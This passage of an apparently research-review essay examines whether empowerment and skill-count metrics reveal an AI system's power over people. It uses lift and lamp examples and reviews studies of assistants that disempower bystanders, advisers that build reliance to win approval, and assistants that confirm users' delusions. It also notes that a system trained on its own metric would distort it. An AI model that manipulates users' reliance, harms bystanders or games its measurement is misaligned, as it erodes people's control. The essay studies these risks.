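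The password is a good example of a decisive resource because it has only two relevant settings, right or wrong, and gives access to most of the site. EELMA identified it without a reward for logging in, which supports the argument that a measure of options can detect resources that open further options.

However, the score compares what follows an action with what usually follows the agent's behaviour in the same state. If an agent entered the right password every time it reached the login page, reaching the page would be enough to predict that it was about to get in. The action would add no information, so its true score would be zero. The method can therefore flag logins by an agent that sometimes fails, but might miss those by a more capable agent that never does.

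Song and colleagues list other limits. One strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, and their measure leaves out indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies added irrelevant controls while holding access to a decisive resource fixed. The retail errors and the off-site browsing came close to this by accident, but those cases compared different models, so the variety of results was not the only difference.

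A direct test could use the lamps and the water valve. Researchers would build ten worlds, with between zero and nine lamps that the agent can set, and make two copies of each. The agent would be able to reach the valve in only one of the two copies. The researchers would train the same method in all 20 worlds, with the same time limit and enough labels for every combination. The discriminator would see the lamps and the water. Before training, someone else would write down the goals that matter, here "the town has water" and "the town has no water". The researchers would then compare the skill count with the number of those goals the agent can reach.

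If training goes perfectly, an agent in a world with m lamps should reach m bits without the valve and m + 1 bits with it. Among worlds with the same number of lamps, the agent with the valve then always has the higher count, so the correlation between bits and control of the water is 1. Across all 20 worlds, the correlation is only about 0.17, because the number of lamps accounts for nearly all the variation in bits. Researchers could report a perfect relationship or a very weak one, depending on which worlds they included.

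Real training might do worse than this, so the experiment should also be run with too few labels. Suppose there are nine lamps, a working valve and only 64 labels. An agent can get the full 6 bits by learning 64 lamp patterns without touching the valve. Another agent might learn 16 lamp patterns, each with the valve open and shut, for a count of 32. The first agent would have twice the count of the second without having learned to control the water.

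Researchers could test language-model agents on a website, adding pages of harmless settings, such as colours and sorting orders, and varying whether the administrator's password works. If effective empowerment rose more with the extra settings than with a working password, an evaluator couldn't use it to tell which agents had gained access to the site's important functions.

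## Whether an agent's repertoire shows its power over people

A skill count describes what a system can do, while people's control depends on what they can still bring about given what the system does. Either can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose a program runs an apartment block. It can send the lift to any of ten floors and set the lobby fountain to any of eight patterns, so its skill count is 80. A resident on the ninth floor uses a wheelchair and needs the lift to reach the street. A key switch on her landing lets her operate the lift herself, whatever the program does.

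| Situation | Skill count | Can she leave, as the program now behaves? | Can she leave, however it behaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| The program learns 248 more fountain patterns | 2,560 | Yes | Yes |
| Instead, the landlord removes the key switch | 80 | Yes | No |
| The program then ignores calls from the ninth floor | 80 | No | No |

The resident loses nothing when the new fountain patterns raise the count 32-fold. When the program stops responding to her calls, she can't leave the building, but the count stays at 80 because the program could already keep the lift on the ground floor. The only change is which skill it uses when she presses the button.

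Removing the key switch is harder to notice because the program doesn't change. The resident can still go out, but only while the program responds to her calls. The landlord has given the program the capacity to remove her control, even though it has no new skills.

Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's power given the policy the robot follows, which corresponds to the third column. Oberman asks what a person can guarantee no matter what an adviser recommends, which corresponds to the last column. This question follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which a person who depends on someone else's goodwill lacks freedom even if that goodwill never ends.

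### Swapping the outcomes leaves the information unchanged

Using mutual information to measure the resident's goal revelation, instead of the program's skill count, still wouldn't show whether she gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation can't distinguish a working control panel from a miswired one that reveals her goal without ever achieving it.

Suppose the resident wants to go either to the street or to the roof garden, with equal probability. The lift takes her to the right place 90% of the time and sticks between floors the other 10%. Before seeing the result, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about her goal. If she arrives, the observer knows what she wanted, but if the lift sticks, the full bit of uncertainty remains. The result therefore gives 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 bits of information about her goal.

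Now someone swaps the wires behind the two buttons. When she wants the street, she arrives at the roof 90% of the time, and when she wants the roof, she arrives at the street just as often. An observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal as well as before, so the result still carries 0.9 bits about her goal, but her chance of attaining each goal has fallen from 0.9 to 0.

The same thing happens with any number of goals. Each goal leads to some distribution of results, and mutual information depends only on the collection of distributions, not on which distribution belongs to which goal. If pursuing one goal never accidentally achieves another, a rearrangement that gives every goal some other goal's results ensures that no goal is ever achieved. No formula based on mutual information alone can therefore guarantee that people achieve any of their goals, and an assistant rewarded according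 to such a formula would have no reason to undo the rearrangement.

This property is harmless for an agent's own skills. If skill 3 ends in the kitchen and skill 40 in the hall, exchanging their labels doesn't affect what the agent can do. The program assigned the labels at random, and an agent that needs to reach the kitchen can look up the new number. A person's goal, by contrast, determines in advance which result counts as success.

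The proof assumes that the resident keeps pressing the same button for the same goal. If she notices the swap and presses the other one, her attainment returns to 0.9. Whether a swap does lasting harm therefore depends on whether people can learn it and get a second attempt.

### Scrambled keyboards and reversed mice

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, dealt with the same problem in interfaces that translate signals such as eye movements or hand gestures into actions. They wanted to improve such an interface without knowing what its user was trying to do. Maximising the mutual information between a command and the next state doesn't achieve this. Shuffling the letters on a keyboard makes typing much harder, but each key still produces exactly one letter, so the mutual information stays the same.

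Their solution relies on how people behave. They assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, and add the information that the current state carries about the command. With x for the command, s for the current state and s′ for the next one, the total is

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′))

If a shuffled keyboard makes people hit keys at random, the first term falls.

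Reddy and colleagues tested this score on records of people typing with their eyes, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The score predicted success in four of five sets of records, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.43. This is useful support for the score, which is calculated without information about the tasks.

In one of the *Lunar Lander* sets, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The software assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so each command carried little information about the next moment. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues instead measured the commands' effect on the end of the game. But they found that this change was needed by looking at the true scores, which someone relying on an unsupervised measure wouldn't have. They acknowledge that choosing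 the delay requires knowing in advance when users want their commands to take effect.

They also had 12 people use a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by a random angle. The program then searched for the angle with the highest score, with at most 300 attempts per person. It tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which reversed every movement. People found the full reversal easy to understand and compensate for, so their commands were clean and the score did not favor the normal mouse.

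The reversed mouse swapped outcomes but did little harm because people had time to learn it. A reversed steering wheel on a busy road would be more dangerous, yet it could still score highly once drivers had adapted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that attainment detects a swap even if we don't assume that confused people behave erratically.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Measuring empowerment doesn't require knowing anyone's goals, so researchers can use it to look for losses among people whose goals are unknown. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else.

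Their test worlds are five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest path to their own goals, though boxes can block the way. When one arrives, it earns a point and gets a new goal.

The assistant learns from a reward that depends only on the user. In one version, the reward is the user's effective empowerment over three steps. In the other, the assistant infers the user's goal and helps with it. After training, the researchers add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. They count the bystander as disempowered if the total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

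They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

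An assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of environments. The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% also includes results for the assistant that inferred goals.

The ability to freeze the bystander increases what the assistant could do to it. Adding this ability left the rate almost unchanged with one reward (31% and 27%) but raised it from 58% to 96% with the other. An observer who knew only what the assistant was able to do couldn't have predicted which would happen.

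Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant has less reason to do this, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

Other losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, which the assistant never moved because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

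The paper counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small. An assistant whose side effects were as often good as bad would score about 50%, so rates of 27% to 56% don't mean that such assistants usually leave bystanders worse off than random behaviour would. The rate also depends on the layouts. In a further set of 110 layouts, where agents had to fetch a key before entering their goal, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106.

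The estimate also departs from the definition, which uses the trained assistant's policy. In the procedure Yang and colleagues describe for estimating empowerment, everyone moves at random except the agent whose influence they are testing. The estimate therefore depends on where the assistant has left the boxes and itself, not on how it would respond to the bystander's next move. In the apartment block, a similar procedure would give the resident the same score whether or not the program answers her calls.

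Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user earned less reward. The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that nothing in the environment determines whether it should. People still have to decide whose losses matter more, even when the measure leaves out goals.

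### What a person can still guarantee

Besides working without a prior over rewards and separating control from luck, Oberman's measure of loss has to meet two more conditions:

- It gives the adviser zero power if its messages have no effect, and the power of an agent that acts directly if the person follows every message.
- It allows a subtraction that yields one number, the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what the actual course of events lets them attain.

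Oberman argues that empowerment fails the last condition. In the apartment block, for example, the resident's influence may fall from 5 bits to 4 because they lost access to the street or because they lost control of a hallway lamp.

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each day between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. An adviser can send one of three messages. The first is a helpful answer, and the second is slightly less helpful but builds reliance. Both steer the person to the easy task, while the third repeats the person's own choice. If the person follows the advice 30% of the time, they can guarantee an average of only 0.7 a day, a loss of 0.3. If they always follow it, they can only guarantee an average of 0.

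The adviser has the same three messages throughout, and the loss comes entirely from the person's growing reliance. Whether reliance grows can depend on the length of a session. With the numbers in Oberman's example, an adviser rewarded for the person's approval can gain by building reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15.

A skill count can reflect this if the observed features O include what the person does. Suppose the adviser recommends each task equally often. If the person ignores the advice, the recommendations make no difference and the count is 1. If they follow it half the time, the count is about 1.24, and if they always follow it, the count is 2. This supports counting, but gaining control of a lamp would also raise the count from 1 to 2.

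Oberman's index also involves a value judgement, because it keeps to the person's initial aims. If someone talks to an adviser and comes to prefer the easy task for good reasons, the index still counts this as a loss. The guarantee also assumes the worst possible advice, though a separate term credits the adviser when its actual advice helps.

### Reading people's power from records

Evaluators of a deployed system may have records of what people tried to do and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the *satisfaction floor*, their minimum for overlapping goals, for use with such records. An evaluator can compute both of its inputs, people's success rate P and the share q of goals that an average trajectory satisfies, by averaging over labelled logs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the floor to track how much power a system's users retain, but they advise against using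 it as a reward, because a system trained on its own measurement would learn to distort it.

The floor guarantees a minimum of goal revelation, not of attainment, so it inherits part of the problem with swapped outcomes. With q = 0.3, as in the earlier example, the floor behaves like this as people's success rate falls:

| Success rate P | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 bits |
| 30% | 0 bits |
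| 0% | 0.51 bits |

When people fail every time, the floor rises again, because consistent failure also reveals what they wanted. An evaluator who saw only the floor might think people were regaining power. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by checking whether P is above or below q, which amounts to looking at the success rate itself.

The evaluator also has to decide which goals belong on the list, what counts as satisfying each one, and where one attempt ends and the next begins. The theorem assumes that every goal on the list is equally common, but people may stop attempting things that never work. If the resident on the ninth floor gives up calling the lift, her failures no longer appear in the records and the success rate rises.

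### When people act against their own values

People can also lose control while keeping all their options. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might send their partner a message written by an AI and then feel that it wasn't really theirs. They could have written a different one, so a measure of attainment might show no loss.

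Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Another copy of Claude rated the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries instead of the users' own words. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, for example when the assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over moral decisions.

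Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs that the harm had actually occurred were less common:

- 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted view of reality.
- 0.018% showed a user taking an action that conflicted with their values.
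- None showed a distorted value judgement.

Sharma and colleagues think that these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The same assistant took part in both, so a count of what it can do would be the same for each.

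In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the mix of people who gave ratings had changed. People's approval is therefore a poor measure of their control. Oberman's adviser, which earns approval by building reliance, shows how approval could rise while control falls.

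The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human judgements, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating one level off could class a moderate case as severe. Two of the authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

This definition leaves the choice of values to each person, but someone still has to judge which of a person's views are authentic. It can also classify cases differently from Oberman's. A driver who follows an app's directions every day might lose the ability to find the way alone. For Oberman, this driver can guarantee less than before, even if the app is excellent and the credit for good advice cancels the loss. For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill isn't disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has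 GPS.

### What the count can still warn about

Given these disagreements, a defender of neutral counts can reasonably reply that every alternative requires an evaluator to settle something contested, such as whose losses matter most, which goals to list or what a person truly values. People with different values can agree on a count of what an AI can do, provided they agree on the observed features. The defender can add that such a count was never meant to describe the people around the AI.

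A stronger argument for skill counts is that developers can compute them during training, before anyone depends on the system. A jump between versions measured in the same way can be an early sign of growing competence. The satisfaction floor requires records of people using the system, and Sharma and colleagues needed more than a million real conversations. By the time such data exist, people may already depend on the system.

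A rise in the count works as an early sign only when the threat comes from a new ability. For example, an observer who tracked the bystander's position might notice that the assistant could now freeze the bystander. The count gives no warning when a system uses an old skill in a new way, or when people lose their fallback, as when the landlord removes the key switch. A jump in the count is therefore a reason to run further tests, though evaluators may still need them when the count is steady.

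Those tests have to begin with the people the agent could affect. For the apartment block, the evaluator would ask who needs the lift, make the program as unhelpful as its skills allow, and see whether the resident on the ninth floor can still get out.
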